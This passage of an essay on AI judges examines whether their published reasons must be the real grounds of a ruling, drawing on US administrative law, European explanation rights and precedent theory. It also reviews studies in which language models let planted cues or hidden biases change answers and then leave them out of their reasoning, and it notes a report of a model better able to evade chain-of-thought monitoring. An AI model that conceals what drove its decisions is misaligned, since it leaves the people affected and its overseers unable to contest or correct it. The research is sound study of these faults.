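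The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then defended its order by citing its experience of reorganisations. The Court agreed that the Commission had wide powers to deal with abuses, but it would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not acted on. It held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that, according to the record, the agency relied on.

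This rule prevents an agency's lawyers from supplying a better reason afterwards, but it doesn't test whether the reason in the agency's opinion was the one that persuaded its members. Justice Hugo Black complained in dissent that the Court could require the Commission to use more words, but that they would hardly make its purpose clearer. The Commission later reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. If a ruling were sent back to an AI judge, it could produce new reasons for the same result in seconds.

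The Court also kept a different rule for lower courts. An appeal court must affirm a correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it, because sending the case back would be wasteful. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that Congress isn't held to its stated grounds either. An AI judge that replaced a trial judge would presumably fall under the lower-court rule, so its real grounds would often not matter on appeal.

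The Court's explanation for the difference, however, suggests a narrower conclusion. Appeal judges can correct a legal ground because they have the power to decide legal questions themselves, but they can't make a finding of fact that belongs to a jury or a policy judgment that Congress has left to an agency. The same reasoning applies to an AI judge. If the dispute is about what the exception means, the appeal judges can settle it, and what determined the AI judge's ruling matters little. If the law leaves the AI judge to weigh evidence or choose a sentence, the appeal judges can't supply a missing judgment, so they need to know that the AI judge actually made one.

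In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that the evidence before him supported this choice. He would have won if the Court had considered only how well his reasons justified it.

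But the case had also brought out more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The Secretary had started working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Officials tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data before the Secretary approached the Attorney General himself. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department, but did not hold that the decision was invalid in substance.

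The majority reasoned that agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can scrutinise their genuine justifications. This reasoning applies equally to an AI judge that settles on a result and then writes the best available rationale. Its opinions can defeat the purpose of scrutiny even if the system is not dishonest.

The ruling does not require full candour, though. A court may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this part with two colleagues, thought a challenger would have to show that the stated reason played no part in the decision. By that test, the deposit opinion would be upheld if the exception and the clerk's note had both contributed. The Court tolerated unstated reasons because politics and interest groups routinely influence policymaking. A judge is not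 similarly free to weigh a clerk's preference, so there is little reason to tolerate unstated reasons in an AI judge.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) protects decision-makers from inquiry into how they reached their decisions. The Secretary of Agriculture had determined what rates market agencies could reasonably charge at stockyards, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached his decision, including how he had studied the record. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, because courts don't probe a judge's mental processes and should show administrators the same respect. *Department of Commerce* repeats the general rule and calls inquiry into motives a substantial intrusion into another branch of government, but it allows an exception where there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

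Most of the reasons for this rule don't apply when the decision-maker is a machine. Questioning a minister takes up official time and may make colleagues less frank in future. Running the deposit case again without the clerk's note has neither effect, and it doesn't rely on the AI judge's own account of its reasons. A more serious worry is that disputes would never end. Thomas feared that accusations of pretext could turn review into an "endless morass of discovery". Reruns take little effort, so every losing party would want them. A court could leave the testing to independent examiners who work across many cases, but the tenant might not learn from their results what decided hers.

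### European rules on explaining automated decisions

European law gives people several rights to reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment. At a minimum, judges must answer the arguments that could determine the outcome. An AI judge could write an opinion that did this even if those answers had played no part in its ruling. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on what the right to a reasoned judgment requires when courts use AI.

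The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice described this as a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works. Most AI tools now used in courts only assist human judges and so fall outside it, but Metikoš and van Domselaar say it would apply to "robot judges". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers tools that assist judges, entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

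Neither law specifies whether an explanation must be faithful or may be a plausible approximation. The difference would matter for a system like Brazil's INACIA, which uses a language model to classify cases as "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive" and to give reasons for each classification. Those reasons are specific to the case but may not be faithful.

The purpose of the GDPR right favours faithful reasons. The Court of Justice said the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, which is difficult if they have been misinformed about the grounds. The Court also suggested that an explanation might tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result, which is close to reporting the outcome of a swap test. If a court reported this for everything in the file, the tenant would learn whether she would have won without the clerk's note.

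The main argument against a strict rule is cost. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that, on an economic view of legal procedure, a court could accept unfaithful explanations if the system saved enough money without causing too many errors. Dworkin's view is stricter because it gives each litigant a right to a correct decision even if society would be better off without it. One proposal is to use only models simple enough for people to inspect directly, but this might exclude language models from legal proceedings altogether because they depend on large neural networks. A more modest rule could require evidence that the main stated ground affected the ruling and that obvious cues did not.

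## The view that published reasons bind later rulings whatever produced them

Other landlords and tenants will read the deposit opinion to learn how long the exception lasts, and their lawyers will quote it in later disputes. On a third view, published reasons from an AI judge are valuable mainly because people outside the case can use them in this way. Once a court has given a reason, it must decide later cases consistently with it, whether that reason or the clerk's note produced the first ruling.

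The view draws on an argument about human judges that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer made in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and restated in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they carry one whenever rain is forecast. A donor who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa shouldn't be surprised when a friend asks for money for another charity that does the same. The donor can still refuse, perhaps because the charities differ in some other way, but must now justify refusing. Schauer calls this a prima facie commitment, which holds unless something outweighs it.

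Schauer compares giving reasons to making promises. Both lead people to rely on what they have heard, and it is wrong to encourage that reliance and then undercut it. The comparison helps explain why a reason's origin might not matter, since a person who makes a promise without meaning to keep it still has to keep it. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions, perhaps most, don't candidly report how the judge reached the decision, so the commitment he describes can't depend on the reasons being faithful.

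### How far a reason reaches

Suppose the AI judge excused the first landlord because that landlord was still waiting for a bill on day 30. A second landlord also receives a bill on day 32 but doesn't send the list until day 36. The stated reason covers this case too. Stevens (2020) writes in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* that a court must either follow an applicable precedent or find a good enough reason to distinguish it, that is, to treat the new case as different. The court might say that the first landlord acted promptly once the bill came and the second didn't. That distinction would be fair, but it adds a condition that wasn't in the first opinion.

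The wording of the reason determines how much the court has committed itself to. Any of the reasons below would support the first landlord's win, but each has different consequences for later landlords.

| Reason for excusing the first landlord | Excuses a list on day 36, after a bill on day 32? | Excuses a list on day 90, after a bill on day 32? | Excuses a list on day 34 from a landlord who was in hospital, with no bill outstanding? |
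|---|---|---|---|
| The list came within two days of the bill. | No | No | No |
| The list came promptly after the bill. | Probably | No | No |
| The landlord was still waiting for a bill on day 30. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The landlord had a good excuse for being late. | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

A broad reason gives more guidance, but it commits the court to results in cases it can't foresee. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives because it restricted privacy, and courts could then rely on the right to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Schauer thinks that judges who give narrow reasons, or none, often do so to keep their freedom in later cases, and not necessarily out of laziness.

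### Holdings and the authority of the court

An opinion's holding binds later courts, but its passing remarks, known as dicta, do not. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (Tyler, 2020) explains that most US courts treat a statement as a holding only if it was necessary for the outcome. Several state courts and one federal appeals court use a broader test that treats any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding. Suppose the tenant had also claimed interest on her deposit, and the AI judge wrote that the statute allows none. She lost anyway, so the outcome didn't require that statement. Most courts could disregard it later, but a court using the broader test would treat it as a holding.

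Neither test depends on what caused the ruling. "Necessary" here means that the opinion's argument for the outcome depends on the statement. The exception is therefore necessary even if the AI judge would have ruled for the landlord without it, and the clerk's note is not part of the holding even if it determined the outcome. Re (2024) observes in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that a holding gets much, if not all, of its content from the justification around it.

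The line between holding and dicta is less firm than it sounds. Schauer points out that any stated reason is broader than the case, so strictly speaking the outcome never requires it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), a case about a defective car, Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a reason that covered manufacturers in general, when one about car makers would have been enough. Schauer suspects that judges tend to call an earlier statement a holding when they want to follow it and dicta when they don't. Yet courts also follow statements they could dismiss as dicta. In *The Scope of Precedent*, Kozel finds that US Supreme Court justices commonly defer to their predecessors' sweeping rationales, and lower federal courts do the same. Schauer attributes this to the advantage a lawyer gains by quoting an earlier court's words, which the other side then has to explain away.

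An opinion's authority comes from the court that issues it, so the same text published by a law professor would bind no one. Law clerks already draft most US judicial opinions, which judges then adopt as their own, and later courts don't investigate a clerk's motives before following an opinion. An opinion that a model drafts and a human judge adopts would fit this practice, but one issued by an AI judge acting alone would fit it less well. Re notes that people often think an opinion has full authority only if the deciding court itself has offered an adequate justification. A legislature could require other courts to follow an AI judge's opinions, but the public might still not regard them as legitimate.

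Sherwin wrote in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 2006 that modern judges openly admit they make law for future cases when they explain their decisions. An opinion is then like a statute, which applies whatever the legislators' motives were. But a statute normally governs future conduct, whereas the tenant loses her deposit under an interpretation that the court announced after the landlord had sent the list. If the clerk's note decided her case, the court's commitment to treat later tenants consistently does not help her.

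### Three senses of "bind"

The claim that an AI judge's opinions bind later rulings can be normative, predictive or causal. The normative claim is that later deciders should follow the opinion. The predictive claim is that someone who has read the opinion can forecast later rulings. The causal claim is that the opinion changes later rulings when a decider sees it, so the day-36 landlord would win more often with the first opinion in the file than without it.

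An opinion can bind in one of these senses and not in another. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court invalidated private agreements that restricted the sale of homes by race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also have covered racially restrictive wills and trespass claims by owners who excluded people because of their race. The Court didn't extend it to all such cases, so a lawyer who relied on it to predict later rulings would have predicted badly. Schauer contrasts this with *New York v. United States* (1992), where the Court held that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme. In 2009 he saw no sign that the Court was unwilling to stand by that reason.

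An opinion can also help predict a later ruling without affecting it. An AI judge with a habit of favouring landlords might excuse the day-36 landlord whether or not it had seen the first opinion. Or the opinion might affect the ruling but be a poor basis for predicting it, for example if it raised that landlord's chance of winning from 20% to 40%.

The rules of precedent determine whether the normative claim is true, so no experiment on a model could refute it. The other claims are about how models behave. A court that relies on published reasons to restrain its AI judge needs the causal claim to be true, because a duty to follow those reasons protects no one if it doesn't affect the rulings.

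### Which deciders an opinion would bind

Courts may have to follow their own earlier decisions, which Tyler calls horizontal precedent, or a higher court's decisions, which he calls vertical precedent. If the same AI judge hears the day-36 case, it is like a court facing its own precedent. But a language model doesn't normally retain a case after deciding it. The first opinion can influence the second ruling only if the system includes that opinion in the prompt or the developer trains the model on it. Otherwise, any consistency comes from the model's tendencies and the similarity of the case files.

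When the court replaces its model with a newer one, the duty to follow precedent continues, just as it does when a human judge retires. But the new model may not share the old one's habits, so lawyers who had learned to forecast rulings from the old model's opinions would have to find out whether the new one interprets them in the same way.

If an AI sat as an appeal court, human trial judges below it would have to apply its holdings. A human appeal court could reject an AI trial judge's reading of the statute. In both cases, the human judges would work from the published text and would not need to know what had happened inside the model.

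But many opinions bind nobody. Busy US appeal courts resolve large numbers of easy cases with short opinions written only for the parties, and under the courts' rules, these opinions have no precedential effect. Schauer finds little fault with this, because it lets a court give the parties reasons without committing itself. An AI judge would probably start with small, numerous disputes such as deposit claims, where its opinions might well have the same status. The commitment argument doesn't justify such opinions. They would have to be valuable because they persuade the parties or truthfully tell them why one of them lost.

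### Stated reasons that don't guide the next ruling

If the clerk's note decided the first case, the AI judge may not follow its own stated reason in the second. Suppose the day-36 landlord has no friend in the clerk's office. The AI judge rules for the tenant and distinguishes the first case by saying that sending the list two days after the bill was prompt, but sending it four days after was not. A third landlord, with a friendly note in the file, sends the list five days after the bill and wins. This time the judge writes that promptness depends on the size of the repair. Each opinion offers a plausible way to reconcile its result with the earlier ones, even though the clerk's notes still determine who wins.

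Human judges can also argue around precedent, but it takes work. Re argues that legal norms have always depended on a scarcity of persuasive argument, since it is expensive to litigate against clear law. A model can draft a plausible distinction in seconds. If precedent restrains people partly because it is hard to argue around, it may restrain an AI judge less.

A defender of the third view can reply that a rationalization that had no effect on the first ruling can still affect the second, because the second decider reads the first opinion before ruling. A human judge who excuses the day-36 landlord because precedent requires it has actually based the ruling on the exception. Conversely, a faithful reason doesn't guarantee consistency, because a judge who relied on the exception once may give it less weight on different facts. Faithfulness in the first case is therefore neither necessary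 nor sufficient for constraint in the second, though it should help, because an exception that determined the first ruling is more likely to determine the next one without any reminder.

This reply has the unwelcome consequence that, if later courts follow the opinion, one clerk's favour to one landlord becomes a rule that costs other tenants their deposits. An appeal court or the legislature can at least correct that rule because it is public, but neither can correct a habit of following clerks' notes that no opinion mentions.

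### Opinions that cost almost nothing

Re predicts that AI will make opinions so easy to produce that courts can attach one to almost every ruling, including denials of appeal and routine trial orders that now come without reasons. He thinks this could give the parties the dignity of an explanation they can understand, but warns that the explanation might be unrelated to the actual basis for the decision.

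Opinions that take little effort to produce are a problem for the commitment argument, because courts now avoid unwanted commitments partly by saying little. A court that automatically explained 10,000 rulings a year would be making commitments that nobody had thought through, and some of them would probably conflict. It could try to honour them all, or it could declare most of the opinions non-binding and lose the benefit that supporters of the third view expect.

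Writing an opinion can also test the decision. Judges sometimes change the outcome after finding that an opinion "will not write". Re expects this to happen less often with AI, which can produce a plausible opinion even for a weak position. His main concern is human judges who use AI to draft, but the point applies more strongly to an AI judge that gives its ruling before its reasons, because any difficulty in defending the ruling comes too late to change it.

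He also sees ways AI could improve deliberation. Judges could ask a model for the best versions of the competing arguments before they make up their minds, and a rule could bar them from using powerful writing tools until they had engaged with those arguments. Another rule could require a neutrally validated AI tool to write a dissent for every opinion, ideally before the court decides. In the deposit case, such a dissent might argue that the exception ended on day 32, when the bill arrived. A later court would then see the weakness in the precedent, though it still wouldn't learn about the clerk's note.

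The comparison with promises assumes that people rely on courts' reasons, and Re thinks they might stop. Once everyone knows that a model can support almost any conclusion in a contested case, readers may judge a ruling by who made it, which interest groups approve of it and what trusted commentators expect it to do. A reason that nobody relies on creates a much weaker commitment. Re acknowledges that his prediction is speculative and considers other outcomes. Better arguments on both sides might make the right answer clearer, or opinions written to please particular audiences might leave each side more certain that it was right. Some courts might ban AI writing tools to protect the authority of human authorship, much as people still admire chess grandmasters who would lose to a computer.

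Re also imagines courts publishing a program that adapts each opinion to its reader, for example by including or omitting citations or jokes. A court that did this would need to name one version as authoritative so that later courts would know which words to follow.

### Answers given in advance

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a different way to bind an AI judge. His thought experiment is set in 2030, in a new country with human legislators and a single state-run language model, Judge.AI, that applies their statutes. Anyone can ask Judge.AI whether a planned action is legal. If the person goes ahead and is prosecuted, Judge.AI must rule as it said it would. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this system because predictability is their only real aim.

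US federal courts don't issue advisory opinions, which answer legal questions outside a live dispute. Kieffaber thinks the ban makes sense only for human courts, because they would pick which questions to answer and would contradict one another. Where a statute has no clear meaning, he doesn't mind how Judge.AI decides, even by flipping a coin, provided that it announces its answer before the person acts and doesn't change it afterwards.

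Kieffaber's argument goes further than Schauer's in disregarding what produced a ruling, because Judge.AI's advance answer would bind even if no reason supported it. Judge.AI would need precedents only to recall its own decisions, if at all, and legislators would fix bad results by amending the statute. Kieffaber concedes that common-law judges, who adjust the law after seeing how it works in real cases, may well produce better law.

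An advance answer could protect the tenant from the clerk's note. Suppose the landlord asks on day 29 whether a list sent two days after a late bill will be in time, and Judge.AI answers no. The landlord's question doesn't include the note. If the final ruling has to match the answer, the note can't change the ruling. If the court allows a mismatch, the tenant can see that something else in the file changed the outcome.

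The guarantee would have to come from outside the model, though. Kieffaber stipulates that Judge.AI is neutral and accurate, but Posner and Saran found that a real model can rule differently when given the same case again. A court using a real model would have to store each answer and enforce it. It would also have to check that the facts of the eventual case matched those in the question. If the landlord asked about one bill and then received two, someone would have to decide whether the difference mattered, which is much the same task as distinguishing a precedent.

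A landlord also learns nothing about day 36 from a coin flip about day 34. Kieffaber expects Judge.AI to decide like cases the same way, but deciding which cases are alike requires a general reason of the kind Schauer describes. Without one, every landlord would have to ask separately, and even perfectly predictable answers could treat similar landlords differently for no reason.

Kieffaber's example is a prosecution, in which the person who asks the question is also the person at risk. A deposit dispute is between two private parties. If Judge.AI told the landlord on day 29 that a late list would be acceptable, its answer would settle the tenant's claim before she had made it. The court could let her contest the answer before it became binding, but that would be close to an ordinary hearing about a list the landlord hadn't yet sent.

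## Influences that models leave out of their stated reasoning

The deposit case assumes that a clerk's note can change an AI judge's ruling without appearing in its opinion. Researchers have measured how often language models leave out such influences, mostly by giving them quiz questions with a suggested answer added to the prompt.

### Counting unstated influences

The usual experiment adds a step to the swap test. The researcher asks the model a question without a cue, records its answer, then asks again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a line saying that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its explanation mentions the professor. The acknowledgment rate is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the cue. Answers that didn't switch are left out because the cue had no visible effect on them.

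Suppose a court tests its AI judge on 100 deposit files in which the tenant won. When the court reruns the files unchanged, four rulings switch to the landlord by chance. When it adds the clerk's note, 34 switch, so the note accounts for about 30 of the changes. If six of those 30 opinions mention the note, the other 24 omit a factor that changed the ruling, and the acknowledgment rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%.

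The court can't tell which of the 34 rulings would have changed anyway, so it doesn't know which tenants lost because of the note. The figure of 24 may also be too low, since an opinion might mention the note only to claim that it didn't affect the ruling.

Rerunning a case without the note is especially important in court. When a model's answer to a four-option quiz question changes at random, it often changes to an option the cue didn't suggest. But a deposit case has only two outcomes, so every random change away from the tenant favours the landlord. Such variation was substantial in Posner and Saran's reruns, and a test that ignored it could wrongly attribute random changes to the note.

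How much the acknowledgment rate matters also depends on how often the cue changes the ruling. In the example, the note changed 30% of the rulings, and 80% of those opinions omitted it, so the note changed the ruling without being mentioned in 24% of all files (0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24). If the note had changed only 1% of the rulings, the same acknowledgment rate would have made that figure 0.8%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this type of experiment in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led a model to a wrong answer, the model wrote a detailed argument for that answer.

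In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of cue to test two models that write long reasoning texts. When a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The texts that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

### What models acknowledge, and where

Both of those models are now old, and later ones have often scored higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using cues that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning text for each switch and judged that 69.7% of the texts relied on the cue, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

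Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so some of the 10,276 switches may have happened by chance.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double its score in Chen's. Young suggests the scores differ because the cues were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the test for acknowledgment was broader. A court therefore shouldn't treat any single percentage as a fixed property of a model.

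The rates also varied with the kind of cue and the method of checking. Young's second method searched the reasoning text for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The last column of the table suggests a rough counterpart for each cue in a court file.

| Cue in the quiz | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel | Possible counterpart in a court file |
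|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% | A record of how the same AI judge first ruled |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% | The clerk's note |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% | An "expected outcome" field in the case record |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% | A forecast of what the appeal court will accept |
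| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% | A leaked draft of the ruling |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor, whose role is closest to the clerk's. Nearly all the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's view. An AI judge could likewise write that it "notes the clerk's recommendation but decides on the statute alone". Readers would take that sentence as a sign of care, even if a swap test showed that the recommendation had changed the ruling.

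A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The figures were 93% and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. An AI judge's published opinion is closer to the final answer than to the reasoning text, because both the opinion and the answer are written for readers.

Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. Some of it may have a simpler explanation: the prompt asked the model only to select an answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. An opinion is longer, so its acknowledgment rate could be higher. Even so, a court that publishes the opinion and discards the reasoning text may lose the only mention of the clerk's note.

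The position of the cue also seems to matter. In most of these experiments it appears beside the question, whereas an AI judge might find the clerk's note in a document that its software has retrieved. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two positions using 15 open-weight models that answered in free text. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt revealed a political leaning, using the same wording whether it appeared in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. It either summarised the leaning or left the model to infer it from something like an email chain.

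The researchers required the reasoning text to state a decision to tailor the answer to the leaning, not just mention the cue. All 15 models met this standard less often when the cue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also met it less often when they had to infer the leaning. Both conditions apply when an AI judge can infer a clerk's preference only from a few emails in the file.

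Coincidence may explain part of the difference. The researchers counted an answer as following the cue if it took the side the cue favored and the model had been uncommitted without the cue. With only two sides, some answers will match the cue by chance, and in those cases the model has no influence to disclose. If retrieved cues are weaker, chance will account for a larger share of their matches. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure depends on where a cue appears than it is of how many decisions have hidden causes.

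Telling models to disclose their influences did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two positions in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

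The reasoning text also did little to help a reviewer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each transcript for signs that the model had tailored its answer. It scored an answer that followed a cue higher than one that didn't about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning text improved this by at most two percentage points, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool.

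The public evidence on the strongest commercial models is harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, states that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning text and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's concern that Astra could evade monitoring rests largely on tests in which the model was told to do so, an instruction a court would have no reason to give.

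*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning text, although the scores were improving in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports. None of the three companies covered the full range of tests that Davies and Bearman recommend. The disclosures don't include a figure comparable to Chen's 25%, so a court can't use them to estimate how often Astra would mention the clerk's note.

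### Influences that nobody planted

Most court files don't contain a line giving the answer, as the files in experiments with planted suggestions do. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in hiring, loan and university admission files. They had a language model propose factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or writing style, and produce two versions of each file that were meant to differ only in that factor. They then compared the decisions of seven models on the two versions.

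Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

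The statistical test compares the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeded with the number in which only the second did. Chance alone should make these numbers about equal, so a clear imbalance suggests that the factor matters. The researchers called an influence unstated if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the changed pairs. The model counted as citing a factor even if it mentioned it only to say it was irrelevant.

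All seven models had at least one unstated influence, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The detected effects favoured women and minority applicants. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 also approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. An AI judge with the same bias would tend to favour parties with lawyers to write for them, and would probably discuss only the merits of their arguments in its opinions.

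Some models' written reasoning was more open than others'. Reasoning from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often included speculation about applicants' backgrounds, sometimes with a note that they were irrelevant to the loan. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly reduce the number of unstated influences. QwQ-32B, which had this training, had the same number on loan decisions as a related model without it.

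The two versions of a file in these experiments may have differed in more than the intended factor, even though a check removed 42% of the proposed factors. About a third of the reported effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, so a factor on their list could be a legitimate one that the model failed to mention, although religion in a loan decision is harder to defend in that way.

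The loan example also shows that a hidden influence can change how a model weighs the facts it discusses. An AI judge might call a two-day delay "prompt" when a clerk supports the landlord and "unexplained" when no one does. Both opinions would discuss the delay, and a reader who saw only one would not notice anything missing.

A cue can affect the reasons even when the outcome stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied five small models that graded pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. When they gave false labels and later corrected them, the graders changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases under the ordinary prompt, although the summaries hadn't changed.

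When the label had not changed the verdict, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still used language that fitted the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The other three models did this in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers' finding that explanations changed greatly overall is hard to trust, because the average change on their scale exceeds what two unrelated texts would normally produce, and the same measure gave far lower values in their other experiments. They tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

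If AI judges behave in the same way, a clerk's note could do harm even in a case the landlord would have won anyway, because it might lead the AI judge to give a broader reason that would excuse more landlords in later cases. A swap test that compared only the rulings would miss this.

### Whether an omission makes an account unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into cue experiments. Every readable explanation leaves things out, and an explanation that omits one cause may still describe the others correctly. They call such an explanation incomplete and reserve "unfaithful" for one that doesn't match the model's actual reasoning.

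They began with three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers left out the cue. They then ran other tests on those explanations, including one that replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small Llama model. By this measure, many of the explanations that omitted the cue still helped produce the answer.

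Another experiment separated two routes by which a cue can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning text, which then affects the answer. To isolate the second route in the deposit case, a court would take a reasoning text that the AI judge wrote with the clerk's note in the file, choosing one that doesn't mention the note. It would paste this text into a run without the note and see whether the landlord became more likely to win. In symbols, with *p* as the probability that the landlord wins:

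- Direct effect = *p*(note, original reasoning) − *p*(no note, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = *p*(no note, reasoning written with the note) − *p*(no note, original reasoning)

Suppose the landlord's chance of winning is 30% with neither change, 45% with only the note added, and 50% with only the reasoning text replaced. The note's direct effect is then 15 points, and its indirect effect through the reasoning text is 20. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, although the reasoning texts did not mention the professor. Results for two larger models were more mixed.

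This is good evidence against the view that the written reasons have no effect on the ruling. An argument about the exception can help the landlord win even if the note prompted the AI judge to make it. But the tenant can object that, without the note, the AI judge would have made a different argument and she would have won.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They generated 128 explanations for each question and kept those that gave the suggested answer. If *n* explanations remain and *c* of them mention the cue, the chance of finding at least one mention in a random selection of *k* is:

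1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose a court reruns one deposit case until the landlord has won 30 times, and six of those 30 opinions mention the note. One opinion picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning it. A reader who saw five picked at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one mention.

When the researchers drew 16 explanations with the professor cue, one small model reached almost 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for the small models with two less conspicuous cues, a metadata tag and a pattern of black squares marking answers. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can report some cues but doesn't always do so, and that other omissions are more likely to be real unfaithfulness.

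That conclusion is weaker than the other results. Any cue a model mentions occasionally will turn up more often in a larger sample, and the flat results could mean the model almost never mentions those cues. Also, only 36% of the mentions flagged by the detection software were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False detections accumulate as the sample grows, which makes the 90% figure doubtful. The researchers repeated the two other faithfulness tests on explanations that didn't contain the cue's words and got similar results, but they don't report doing so for this one.

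A court also publishes only one opinion. If that opinion omits the note, the tenant doesn't learn about it, even if the AI judge would have mentioned it in another run. Repeated sampling could still help an examiner, who might find in the twentieth opinion an influence that the first left out.

The reply limits what the cue experiments prove. If models acknowledge a cue 25% of the time, the other 75% of explanations aren't necessarily fabricated, because the reasons they give may also have affected the answer. An explanation that mentions the cue may still be inaccurate elsewhere. The experiments still show that cues change answers and that models often fail to disclose them. Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it a serious risk.

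The results on loans and hiring are least affected by this criticism because they concern omission itself. Whether an omission is serious depends on what the explanation is for. A student trying to understand a geometry problem may not care that a hint prompted a correct derivation, but a litigant who wants to contest a ruling will care about a hidden influence on it.

### From quiz answers to court opinions

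These experiments establish that a model can respond to a cue and give relevant reasons that leave the cue out. Researchers have found this in multiple-choice answers, free-text answers and yes-or-no decisions about people. None of the experiments measured how often an AI judge's opinion omits what changed its ruling, but it would be surprising if models stopped leaving out such influences when asked for a judicial opinion.

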